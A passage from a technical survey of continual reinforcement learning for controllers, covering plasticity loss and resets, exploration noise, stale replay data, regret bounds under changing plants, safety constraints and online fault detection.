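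Two remedies largely preserved plasticity in the ant experiments. Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Continual backpropagation trains the network as usual but also resets the least useful units. Dohare and colleagues combined it with mild weight decay. It scores each unit by a running average of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A reset gives the unit random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no effect on the network's output at first. Resets are rare. In one image experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 updates.

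In 2026, McCutcheon and colleagues ran a longer version of the ant experiment, SlipperyAnt. Training lasted 400 million steps, and the friction coefficient changed every 20 million steps to a new value between 0.02 and 2.0. They ran each method with 15 random seeds, and all methods used PPO with Adam. They counted a collapse when the episode return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. The lowest possible return is around −2,000, and every method reached a peak of at least about 6,000.

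Their own method, calibrated partial resets, replaces occasional full resets with many small ones. Every 1,000 updates, each unit's incoming weights W move a fraction r towards fresh random values ξ:

W ← (1 − r)W + rξ.

The unit's outgoing weights shrink by the same fraction, r. This fraction depends on the unit's utility, the average size of the gradient on its incoming weights relative to the rest of the layer. In SlipperyAnt, r is 1.5 per cent for units at or below average utility, but only about 0.05 per cent for a unit 25 per cent above average. Without any learning in between, 46 resets of 1.5 per cent would halve a unit's old weights.

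The study compared this method with continual backpropagation and two other methods that fully reset units, ReDo and ReGraMa. ReDo chooses which units to reset by their outputs, and ReGraMa by their gradients. Another method, Shrink and Perturb, shrinks all weights slightly and adds random noise. The returns below are averages over the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Peak return | Final return |
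|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
| ReDo, full resets | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| ReGraMa, full resets | 6,804 | 4,635 |
| Continual backpropagation, full resets | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| Calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |

Adam alone had the second-highest peak return but the lowest final return, so good early performance did not indicate stability. Full resets helped, but unevenly. The middle half of ReDo's runs ended with returns between about −1,800 and 5,500. Calibrated partial resets were the only method without a collapse in any of the 15 runs. This was still true when McCutcheon and colleagues lowered the collapse threshold to 4,000, at which Adam and every full-reset method collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. At a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and ReGraMa had no collapses either, but their peaks were barely high enough for a fall of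 that size.

The dormant-unit ratio began to rise faster in several methods after 200 to 300 million steps, around the time their returns declined. Under continual backpropagation, the ratio stayed nearly flat but collapses still occurred, so a low ratio does not guarantee stability. Collecting more data before each update delayed both the growth in dormant units and the collapse under Adam, but did not prevent them.

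The results from McCutcheon and colleagues are good evidence that gentle resets can stabilise PPO on a simulated humanoid when friction changes, but they cover only one robot and one kind of change. Calibrated partial resets ended with a return of 4,611, against 4,001 for ReGraMa, and the ranges of the two overlapped. McCutcheon and colleagues say their measurements do not fully identify why the method works, and they make no claim about changes in rewards, sensors or the robot's body. The returns also cover only the current friction, so they do not measure whether the controller forgets how to handle earlier friction levels.

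How long a given number of steps takes on a real plant depends on how often the controller acts. At ten steps a second, 3 million steps take three and a half days and 400 million take 15 months. A heating controller that acts every five minutes would need 28 years to reach 3 million steps, though it might degrade sooner if it made many updates from each record.

### Shrinking exploration noise

Dormant units are not the only explanation for the ant's collapse. PPO controllers with continuous actions usually draw each action from a bell curve whose mean μ comes from the network and whose standard deviation σ sets the amount of exploration. Training often shrinks σ, since noise spoils an action that is already good. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that this also makes the learning problem harder.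 The gradient of the log-probability of action a with respect to the mean is

(a − μ)/σ².

The difference a − μ is typically about as large as σ, so the gradient grows as 1/σ. The curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ², so the largest stable learning rate shrinks as σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients grow about tenfold and the largest stable learning rate falls about a hundredfold. Plasticity loss can therefore come with exploding gradients as well as vanishing ones. Grieco and colleagues confirmed the growth rates of the gradient and the curvature by repeatedly resetting σ while training a simulated robot arm.

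Adam takes oversized steps when gradients suddenly grow, because it divides a short-term average of the gradients by the square root of a longer-term average of their squares, which responds more slowly. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a steady gradient that suddenly grows tenfold produces steps almost five times the normal size ten updates later. Using the same decay rate for both averages avoids this surge, but it only delayed the ant's collapse.

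Such jumps show up as a growing gap between successive policies. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this gap in several simulated robots whose performance declined under PPO with Adam. The gap grew during training, while limiting the size of the weights kept it small and prevented the decline. The gap can also grow because the policy's standard deviation σ shrinks, even if the mean action μ is not changing faster. If μ moves by 0.1, the standard measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.02 when σ is 0.5 but 2 when σ is 0.05.

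Grieco and colleagues tested how much σ explains by running 100 seeds of the ant task with changing friction. They recorded how σ changed under weight decay, then imposed the same schedule on standard PPO without weight decay. PPO with the imposed schedule performed about as well as PPO with weight decay. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented collapse, but reward stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. When the trained policies acted without noise, continual backpropagation scored about 20 per cent below both weight decay and the imposed schedule, although Dohare and colleagues had ranked it above weight decay.

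Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain the success of these remedies. That is convincing for PPO on this task, but σ can't explain all plasticity loss, because Dohare and colleagues' image classifiers lost plasticity without any exploration noise. A useful next test would be to record σ under calibrated partial resets.

The same study locked one joint of a simulated seven-joint arm after training, then continued training. Policies that restarted with a large σ adapted much better than those that did not. On a real arm, the restarted policy averaged a score of 0.045 over 50 target positions, compared with about −0.01 for the alternatives. The score rewards accurate position and orientation. All the learning took place in simulation, and the real arm ran one frozen policy per method, so the test shows that the adapted skill transferred to hardware but not whether learning on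 the hardware would have been safe.

Letting a learner set its own exploration noise can also damage its policy quickly. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a robot policy collapsed on at least one task within 40 training iterations in all three runs with learned noise. With fixed noise, two of three runs ended far below their starting level. A separate rule that controlled the noise kept all three runs close to their starting level, so the policy also gained little from training.

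### Actions stuck at their extremes

Exploration can also disappear while σ stays large. Many policies keep actions within bounds by passing the network's output z through the function a = tanh(z), which lies between −1 and 1. If −1 closes a valve and 1 opens it fully, then at z = 4 the valve is more than 99.9 per cent open, and adding noise of 0.5 to z in either direction changes a by less than 0.002. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) warns that such saturation can have a disastrous effect on exploration. The gradient shrinks too, because the slope of the function, 1 − a², falls from 1 at z = 0 to about 0.01 at z = 3 and about 0.001 at z = 4, so the learner can barely correct an output that has drifted this far.

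The visible symptom is a valve that stays at one limit or jumps between the two. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this as the share of action components whose size exceeds 0.95. On one simulated humanoid task, the share was 0.7 per cent for one learning method and 92.3 per cent for another. Because the share can differ this much between methods, a rise from a controller's own earlier value is more informative than any universal threshold.

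Extreme actions are sometimes correct. In bang-bang control, for example, the best policy switches between full power in opposite directions. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) added a push towards the action limits to help a learner reach them. In a toy bang-bang task, actions became more extreme but return fell. The ordinary learner could already reach the limits, and the hard part was timing the switch.

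*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) avoids saturation by clipping z before applying tanh, and *VRL3* (2022) penalises large values of z. Saturation did little harm in some of the VRL3 tasks, possibly because VRL3 adds noise after the tanh, so the noise still changes the action. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) penalises large changes between successive actions in a simulated aircraft that learns in flight, and automatically increases the penalty whenever a change exceeds the limit.

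### Stale records and the data loop

A change in the plant makes some of the old records in a replay buffer wrong. Suppose opening a valve by a tenth used to warm a room by 2 °C in an hour, but a partly blocked pipe has cut this to 1 °C. If the buffer holds 100,000 records, 10,000 of them from after the blockage, a learner that samples them evenly will estimate the effect at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 °C. The controller therefore recovers slowly after a change, and a larger buffer makes recovery slower. Engineers can check for this by comparing the learner's prediction error on the newest records with its error on the whole buffer.

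New records also lose influence simply because the buffer grows. After k episodes, the latest one makes up 1/k of the data. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified learner that the latest episode's contribution to the gradient shrinks at the same rate. The result leaves out the additional gradient from changes in the learner's own value targets. In a buffer of fixed size, the latest episode's share stops shrinking once the buffer is full.

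Their remedy, sample weight decay, draws recent records more often. Despite the similar name, it does not shrink the network's weights. A record's sampling weight is

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T),

where T sets how quickly records lose weight. In the valve example, with ages counted in records, T = 20,000 and w_min = 0, three quarters of the samples would come from after the blockage, and the estimate would be 1.25 °C.

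Wu and colleagues report improvements of 13.7 to 30.1 per cent on standard simulated tasks. Sampling old records more often did worse than sampling evenly and weakened the gradients, which supports their explanation. But the plants in these tasks don't change, so old records stay correct and are outdated only because they reflect the behaviour of earlier policies. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when records are wrong. In a plant whose conditions vary with the seasons, the method would also discard winter records during the summer.

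Fresh records bring a different problem, because the policy being trained also produces them. A walking robot that begins to fall early in each episode records mostly falls. It then has less and less new data for estimating how to walk, so the next update may be worse, making the robot fall even earlier. Unlike a bursting adaptive controller, which learns from its own violent swings, a fallen robot may learn very little about walking. On a reward chart, this loop appears as a decline that speeds up and does not recover. In the records, the share of useful conditions, such as time spent upright, shrinks.

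Errors in value estimates can start the loop. *Zero Collapse* (2026) compares two algorithms on a task with abrupt jumps in reward. REINFORCE, which learns from the returns it has collected, kept its reward high. An actor-critic learner, which relies on learnt value estimates, collapsed late in two of three runs at one setting and in all three at a higher one. Three runs per setting are too few to rank the two algorithms in general.

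### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Many of these remedies pull the weights towards chosen values θ₀, as leakage does in adaptive control. They differ in the choice of θ₀ and in the strength s of the pull, where s = 1 moves a weight all the way to θ₀ in one step.

| Remedy | Values θ₀ | Strength s |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Zero | The same for all weights |
| Full reset | Random for incoming weights, zero for outgoing | 1 for a few units |
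| Calibrated partial reset | Random for incoming weights, zero for outgoing | Small, and largest for units of low utility |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights learnt in earlier conditions | Largest for weights that mattered then |

The first three protect the ability to learn, but they can make forgetting worse. A unit that matters only in winter may have a small output and a small gradient all summer, so a reset method would overwrite it as unused. Stronger resets also lower current performance. McCutcheon and colleagues found that the ant gradually declined when the pull was too weak and reached a lower peak return when it was too strong.

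Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects old skills instead. After training in one condition, it stores the weights θ* and estimates the importance F_i of each one, meaning how strongly the network's outputs in that condition depend on it. In the next condition, the learner minimises

(error on new data) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where λ sets the overall protection. In the two-parameter heating policy, both weights stood at 0.4 after winter and were equally important. With F₁ = F₂ = 1, λ = 1 and half the squared error as the error on summer data, training stops at w₁ = 0.25 and leaves w₂ at 0.4. The valve then opens to 0.25 in summer instead of 0.1, and to 0.65 in winter instead of 0.8. The policy has forgotten less and learnt less, even though w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.7 would be right for both seasons. The method misses this solution because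 it protects each weight separately, and so penalises a fall in w₁ even when a rise in w₂ would make up for it. It can also protect obsolete skills: if the boiler has aged, last winter's weights are no longer right for winter.

Giving each condition its own policy, with separate parameters, prevents interference, so summer updates cannot damage the winter policy. But the controller must then recognise which condition it is in, and each policy learns from only part of the data. Inactive policies also don't adapt to changes that affect all conditions. If a pump wears out over the summer, the summer policy can adapt gradually, but the winter policy has had no training with the worn pump when it takes over in November. A common compromise is to share most of the network and keep separate output layers, which reintroduces some interference in the shared part.

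### Learning from a faulty reward

A learner can also do harm when its network is healthy and its updates work exactly as intended. Suppose a heating controller should hold a room at 21 °C, and its reward is

R = −(measured temperature − 21)².

If the thermometer reads 2 °C high, a room at 19 °C gives a reading of 21 °C and a perfect reward of 0. A room at the correct temperature of 21 °C gives a reading of 23 °C and a reward of −4. Training therefore leads the controller to hold the room 2 °C too cold. The error does not show up in the reward chart, and the dormant-unit ratio, rank and gradients can all look normal too.

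A conventional controller with the same thermometer would make the same error, but it would recover as soon as someone repaired the sensor. A learning controller may take longer. If its policy reads an accurate thermometer and the faulty one is used only to calculate the reward, training teaches the policy to hold the accurate reading at 19 °C. The policy keeps doing this after the repair until new rewards correct it.

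Comparing the learner with the baseline controller on recorded reward would wrongly favor the learner. A baseline that uses the accurate thermometer keeps the room at 21 °C and scores −4, while the learner keeps it at 19 °C and scores 0. Detecting the error requires information that the reward leaves out, such as the accurate thermometer's readings or complaints from the occupants.

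## How fast can a learner follow a changing environment?

Even a learner with a healthy network and a correct reward lags behind a changing plant. It needs several measurements to distinguish a change from noise, and the plant keeps changing while the learner collects them. No algorithm can eliminate this lag entirely, and a problem with a single unknown number shows why.

### A tracking problem

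Suppose a controller has to know a number θ, such as the rate at which a building loses heat. Between steps, θ moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. At each step the controller receives a measurement of θ with noise of variance r, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards that measurement. If e is the error just before one measurement, the error just before the next is

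e′ = (1 − α)e + αv − w,

where v is the measurement noise and w is the latest movement of θ. The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the error has settled, its variance E is the same at every step:

E = (1 − α)²E + α²r + q, which gives E = (α²r + q)/(2α − α²).

The α²r term comes from noise and the q term from lag. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, they contribute as follows.

| α | Part due to noise | Part due to lag | E |
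|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 |

At α = 0.01, the estimate averages over so many old measurements that the noise cancels, but it lags behind θ. At α = 0.5, the estimate keeps up with θ but absorbs half of the noise in every measurement. The best value is about 0.095, which gives an error of 0.105, but finding it requires q, which is rarely known in the field. The error doesn't shrink with experience and is still 0.105 after a million steps, so the accumulated squared error grows in proportion to time.

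Reinforcement learning is harder than tracking θ, because a measurement of θ arrives whatever the controller does. A reinforcement learner sees only the results of the actions it takes. If an action it gave up last year has since become the best one, its recent records don't show this. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in bandits, which are decision problems with a set of options and no changing state. When noise is low, the learner needs fewer trials to evaluate each option, but it must still keep checking options that may have improved since it last tried them.

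### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

For a plant that runs without interruption, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define dynamic regret, the shortfall against the best policy for each moment, over T steps as

Σ_t (ρ*_t − expected reward at step t),

where ρ*_t is the average reward per step that the best policy would earn if the plant stayed as it is at time t. If this sum grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to zero.

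No algorithm can achieve that on a plant that changes without limit, so the theorems include a variation budget B, the total change in rewards and transitions:

B = Σ_t max |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)| + Σ_t max Σ_{s′} |p_{t+1}(s′ | s, a) − p_t(s′ | s, a)|.

Each maximum is over all states and actions. Suppose a cooling action that failed one time in ten begins to fail one time in three. Its probabilities of success and failure each change by about 0.233, so the fault uses about 0.47 of the budget, whether it develops overnight or over a year. A repair that restores the original failure rate uses another 0.47, as does a second fault of the same size.

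### Sliding windows

A learner with a sliding window uses only its last W records. The best W follows from the same trade-off as the best α. Suppose that only the rewards change. Each change stays in the window for about W steps, so stale records add at most about BW to the total loss. Averaging W noisy records leaves an error of about 1/√W per step, which adds about T/√W over T steps. The two losses are equal when W = (T/B)^(2/3), and the total loss is then about B^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

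Changing transitions can also make an easily reached state look almost unreachable, as Cheung and colleagues demonstrate with a two-state plant. In a simplified version, a machine has two switches, exactly one of which works at any time, and pressing the working one moves the machine to its other state. If the switches swap roles occasionally and the learner happens to press the dead one almost every time, a window of 1,000 steps might show one switch working once in 251 presses and the other never working. The learner's estimate would then be that the other state is almost unreachable, although one press of the working switch would have reached it at any moment.

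Cheung and colleagues therefore make the learner more optimistic. It allows for transition probabilities somewhat further from its averages than noise alone would justify, and plans as if the most favourable ones were true. The best window is then proportional to √(T/B), and the loss grows as (B + 1)^(1/4) · T^(3/4). If B is unknown, a second learning algorithm can choose the window by trying different lengths in successive blocks of time, and the loss still grows at the same rate.

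Sliding windows also help when the plant has continuous states. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, split the error of a learned plant model into ordinary uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, and a bias that grows with the change since the oldest record. The model's confidence estimate covers only the uncertainty, so a model trained on years of data can have low estimated uncertainty and still be wrong. On a simulated pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, learners with a sliding window or regular resets recovered, while a learner that kept all its data failed to adapt.

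### Restarts

A learner can also forget by erasing everything it has learned at intervals. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, restart a learner on a schedule, with the number of restarts proportional to B^(2/3) · T^(1/3). The learner's loss grows as B^(1/3) · T^(2/3), but setting the schedule requires knowing B.

Each restart sets the estimated value of every action to the highest value possible, so the learner tries everything again. This does little harm in a simulator, but on a running furnace it means a new round of risky exploration. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes raising each estimate only by the largest amount the change could have added to it, and restarting only when the expected gain exceeds the reward lost while relearning. Suppose a learner now scores 60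 points a week, scored 100 at its best, and scored 20 in the week it spent learning. With ten weeks left, carrying on should yield 600 points, while restarting should yield 20 + 9 × 100 = 920. With only one week left, carrying on should yield 60 points and restarting only 20.

These and related changes cut dynamic regret by 74 per cent in one simulated environment and 91 per cent in another. But the rule assumes that the learner can earn its best past reward again. If wear has made that reward unattainable, the rule predicts a gain that restarting cannot produce.

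### Why steady change costs something at every step

Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some changing plant causes a loss of at least order B^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their proof divides time into L segments of T/L steps and gives the learner a new problem in each, so that nothing it learnt before helps. Differences in reward smaller than about √(L/T) are too small to detect within a segment, so the learner can't reliably identify an action that is best by about this much. It then loses about √(L/T) per step, or √(LT) in total. Each new segment uses about √(L/T) of the budget B, so L can be as large as B^(2/3) · T^(1/3). Substituting this into √(LT) gives the bound.

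If the plant changes by an average of c per step, then B = cT and the bound becomes c^(1/3) · T. The loss grows in proportion to time, as it did in the tracking problem. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) draws the same conclusion for gradual change that never slows, and *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) does so for optimisation problems whose objective keeps changing without restriction.

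A proportional loss can be small. An eightfold reduction in c halves the bound, and a learner may lose very little per step if the plant changes slowly. Wear in one direction doesn't count as steady change in this sense, because rewards between 0 and 1 can't fall forever, so such wear uses a limited amount of budget. Change that continues at the same rate for years has to come from things that go back and forth, such as seasons, loads, and repeated wear and repair.

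### When nobody knows the budget

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) removes the need to know B with the MASTER algorithm. MASTER schedules several copies of an ordinary learner, some for short periods and some for long ones. At each step it follows the scheduled copy with the shortest period. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the reward that the best policy can earn. MASTER restarts if rewards fall too far below these estimates, which suggests that the plant has got worse. It also restarts if a copy earns clearly more than the lowest estimate so far, which suggests that some neglected policy has improved.

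If the plant stays constant within each of L periods, MASTER's loss grows as the smaller of √(LT) and B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T. The table compares the results for a million steps (T) and a budget (B) of 10, where the highest possible total reward is one million.

| Result | Must know B? | Growth of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, Cheung and colleagues | No, with automatic tuning | (B + 1)^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | 58,000 |
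| Scheduled restarts, Mao and colleagues | Yes | B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 22,000 |
| Restarts with automatic tuning, Mao and colleagues | No | B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | 53,000 |
| MASTER, Wei and Luo | No | B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T, or √(LT) if smaller | 23,000 or less |
| Lower bound, Mao and colleagues | – | B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 22,000 |

These values leave out constants, logarithms and the size of the plant, all of which can be large. The lower bound grows with the cube root of the number of states times the number of actions. A plant with three measurements of ten levels each has 1,000 states. With ten actions, the 22,000 becomes about 460,000, nearly half of all the reward available. MASTER's rate for plants that run without interruption also requires a bound on how long it takes to get from any state to any other. Without that bound, or knowledge of L or B, the loss has an extra term of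 order T^(3/4).

Gerogiannis and colleagues include the constants left out of MASTER's original analysis. They prove that neither of MASTER's tests can raise an alarm in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, so in shorter runs it behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. In runs shorter than about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, its guarantee is weaker than the trivial one that a learner can't lose more than all the reward. At ten steps a second, runs of these lengths would take about four years and more than a million years. In their simulated bandit problems, MASTER consistently did worse than learners that restarted when a change detector raised an alarm.

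Even a learner that knows exactly what has changed may need time to work out the consequences. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that when the reward or transition probabilities change for a single action in a single state, updating the value function takes, in the worst case, almost as many operations as there are states. The proof assumes a widely accepted conjecture about computational difficulty.

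### When there is a safety limit

A constrained decision process adds a cost to each step and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit d. When such a process changes, a learner that falls behind can lose reward or exceed the limit. Later gains can make up for lost reward, but they can't undo damage such as a burst pipe. A limit on total cost also gives weak protection at any given moment, because a controller can incur very high costs for an hour and still meet the limit by being cautious for a week.

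The tracking problem shows how lag affects safety and reward. Suppose θ is the highest safe pressure in a vessel, it drifts as before, and all the random terms are normally distributed. A controller that sets the pressure equal to its estimate of θ exceeds the true limit half the time. To exceed it on only about 2.3 per cent of steps, the controller must stay below its estimate by two standard deviations of the estimation error. That margin is 0.65 at the best α, but 1.42 at α = 0.01 and 1.18 at α = 0.5. At every step the controller gives up the reward it could have earned within the margin, and the expected number of breaches still grows in proportion to time.

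Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, points out that the constraint itself can go out of date, and that methods for changing constrained processes often treat it as fixed or leave its updating to someone else. The paper's system, LILAC+, forecasts the conditions and calculates

ρ = (speed of adaptation required) / (speed the controller can achieve).

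If a road's friction coefficient is expected to fall by 0.03 a minute over ten minutes, and the controller can safely follow a change of 0.02 a minute, then the ratio of the two rates, ρ, is 1.5 and the system tightens its limits before the change arrives. The system estimates the rate the controller can follow from the largest recent change it handled without switching to a backup.

In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ had fewer violations than learners with fixed constraints or no constraints, and its reward remained competitive. But it received the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise directly from the simulator, and a real vehicle would have to infer them. Its guarantees assume that detection and forecasts are accurate and that a safe action always exists.

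### Forecasting the change

The lower bound assumes that each change is unrelated to earlier ones, but many changes follow a pattern. If θ in the tracking problem rises by 0.05 each step, an estimate with α = 0.1 lags it by 0.5 on average. A learner that also estimates the slope can remove this lag.

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to whole policies with a method called Prognosticator. The method stores past actions and the probability with which the controller chose each one. It uses these to estimate how a candidate policy would have scored in each past episode, giving more weight to episodes that the candidate would have been likely to produce. It then fits a curve to the scores, extends the curve into the future, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the forecast score.

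Suppose policy A would have scored 10, 9 and 8 in the last three episodes, and policy B 4, 6 and 8. The averages favour A by 9 to 6, but straight lines fitted to the scores give forecasts of 7 for A and 10 for B in the next episode. Each forecast is a weighted sum of the three scores with weights −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, so B's low score in the oldest episode raises its forecast. If the errors in the scores are independent, the forecast also has seven times the variance of the average.

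Prognosticator had lower regret than two reactive methods when conditions changed in simulated insulin dosing, product recommendation and pursuit of a moving goal. In insulin dosing, where the estimates were noisiest, only a variant designed to reduce their variance did well. When nothing changed, weighting all past data equally was best in two of the three tasks. The comparison used the best of 2,000 settings for each algorithm in each task, a search that would be impossible on a working plant. Prognosticator also assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the controller's actions don't cause the change.

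*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes forecasting the next decision process and training a policy for it in advance. The method assumes that the controller can observe, with some noise, a parameter that fully describes the change. For a heating controller, outdoor temperature might come close to being such a parameter, but the controller would have no such measurement of a hidden leak.

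### Adapting through memory

Run and Ding survey policies with fixed weights, which can also follow a change. Such a policy chooses action a with probability π(a | o, C), where o is the current observation and C is the record of recent interaction. A new entry in C can change the very next action, but the network can adjust only in ways it learned in its original training.

Memory involves the same trade-off between noise and lag, because C has a limited length. A controller that acts every five minutes and keeps its last 1,000 steps remembers only about three and a half days. Some systems therefore keep a larger store and retrieve the records that seem relevant, which could include last winter's when the cold returns. Run and Ding warn that similar or highly rewarded records may no longer be valid, for instance because the boiler has aged.

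Average reward doesn't show whether a policy can reject stale evidence, so they recommend measuring the policy's sensitivity to outdated records. They also list a theory of limited, stale memory as an open problem, so these policies have no general guarantee like those for windows and restarts.

### Assumptions that real plants break

The main theorems on windows and restarts assume a finite list of states that the controller can observe, but a furnace has continuous temperatures and hidden wear. Iten and colleagues allow continuous states but assume that the plant returns to a starting condition after each episode, which a furnace in continuous operation does not do. Cheung and colleagues need no episodes but assume that some policy can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. This assumption rules out permanent damage, so their learner can explore without risking it.

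Cheung and colleagues also assume that the plant changes independently of the policy. The robot that wears out its motors by running violates this assumption. Because running is the better choice on any single day, a robot that always runs has zero dynamic regret, even though it ends up worse off than one that always walks.

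## How can degradation be detected while the controller runs?

Restarting a learner or handing control to a backup helps only if the problem is detected in time. A change detector is a statistical test that runs continuously and raises an alarm when a signal's behaviour changes. Engineers choose which signal to test and how much evidence to require before an alarm. Requiring less evidence lets them find faults sooner but produces more false alarms, each of which may lead to a needless restart.

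### Signals and their blind spots

| Signal | What a change can indicate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Worse control, whatever the cause | Faults the controller compensates for, and errors in the reward itself |
| Constraint cost | Operation past a safety limit | Rising risk before the first breach |
| Prediction error of a plant model | A plant or sensor that responds differently | A damaged policy on an unchanged plant, or a change the model has already relearnt |
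| Value error | Returns that differ from the learner's estimates | Poor performance that the value function has come to predict correctly |
| Action statistics | Compensation for a fault, saturation, shrinking exploration | Harm from the usual actions on a changed plant |
| Network health | Dormant units, growing weights, falling rank | Faults in the plant, the sensors or the reward |

A reward computed from a faulty thermometer can look perfect while the rooms are cold, so the reward needs at least one independent check. Constraint cost is slow to reveal degradation because breaches are rare. Suppose a plant normally breaches a limit once in 1,000 hours and the rate doubles. Two breaches in the next 1,000 hours instead of one could easily be chance. Seeing 20 breaches instead of 10 would be convincing, but that would take about 10,000 hours, which is more than a year. The distance to the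 limit is more useful because it can be measured every hour.

The value error is the bracketed term in the learning rule, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which averages about zero when V predicts returns correctly. If the true return falls from 100 to 70, the error turns negative until learning lowers V to 70. It then averages about zero again, although the return is still 30 points lower than before.

Signals measured at every step can react sooner than reward totals. In 168 trials in *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), a monitor of the interaction between controller and environment raised an alarm after a median of 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for a monitor of reward. The alarm limit was three standard deviations from normal. If measurements are independent and normally distributed, a single one crosses this limit by chance about once in 370 windows, and a monitor that tracks several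 raises false alarms more often. A fair comparison of delays therefore requires equal false alarm rates.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a fixed policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several accurately detected corrupted readings and sudden switches in conditions. Delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to particular actions were harder to detect. A delayed reading has a normal value but arrives late, so a detector that checks each reading against its usual range misses it.

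### How feedback and learning hide a fault

Suppose a heating system delivers 10 kW with its valve fully open, and proportionally less when the valve is partly closed. The building needs 5 kW. As the boiler weakens, a feedback controller opens the valve further to hold the temperature.

| Boiler strength | Valve opening | Heat delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 kW |
| 70% | 71% | 5 kW |
| 50% | 100% | 5 kW |
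| 40% | 100% | 4 kW |

The boiler loses half its heating capacity before the rooms get any colder, so a reward based on temperature stays flat until then. The valve opening shows the decline much earlier, but it also rises in cold weather, so engineers have to compare it with the opening that the same weather used to require. They also need to allow for the coldest expected day. If that day requires 8 kW, the boiler is already too weak for it once its capacity falls below 80 per cent of the original 10 kW.

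Continued learning can hide a fault that the original policy would have exposed. A frozen policy that sets the valve from the outdoor temperature alone would leave it at 50 per cent, so the rooms would cool as soon as the boiler weakened. A controller that is still learning would open the valve to 71 per cent because that now works better, which restores the reward but removes the early warning that cooling rooms would have given.

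A plant model that keeps learning has the same problem, because its prediction error shrinks again as it learns the weakened boiler's behaviour. A frozen copy of the model from installation provides a fixed reference, but frozen monitors can also go out of date. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot's gripper had worn in a way its camera could not see. A failure monitor that kept learning raised an alarm 3.5 seconds into a failed attempt. The frozen monitor raised no alarm, because its risk score peaked at 0.71, just below its threshold of 0.73. The example is hand-picked and not typical, but it is a reason to run a frozen and an updated monitor together.

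### Monitoring the room left for recovery

Another approach is to estimate directly how much the controller can still correct. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, tested this on a simulated plant with one state:

x_{t+1} = 1.08x_t + b_t u_t + w_t.

Here x is the deviation from the setpoint, u the action, w a small disturbance and b the strength of the actuator. Without control, deviations grow by 8 per cent a step. The usual controller applies u = −0.5x, which multiplies each deviation by 1.08 − 0.5b. They shrink quickly when b = 1 but grow if b falls below 0.16.

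The monitor estimates b from recent data. It then calculates the share of a reference range, from −0.75 to 0.75, in which the usual controller can keep the next state inside the range despite any disturbance of up to 0.08:

c = min{1, (0.75 − 0.08) / (0.75 · |1.08 − 0.5b|)}.

This share starts to fall when b drops below about 0.37. At b = 0.28 it reaches 0.95, the threshold for switching to a stronger but less efficient backup controller. The usual controller is still stable there, so the reward may still look normal.

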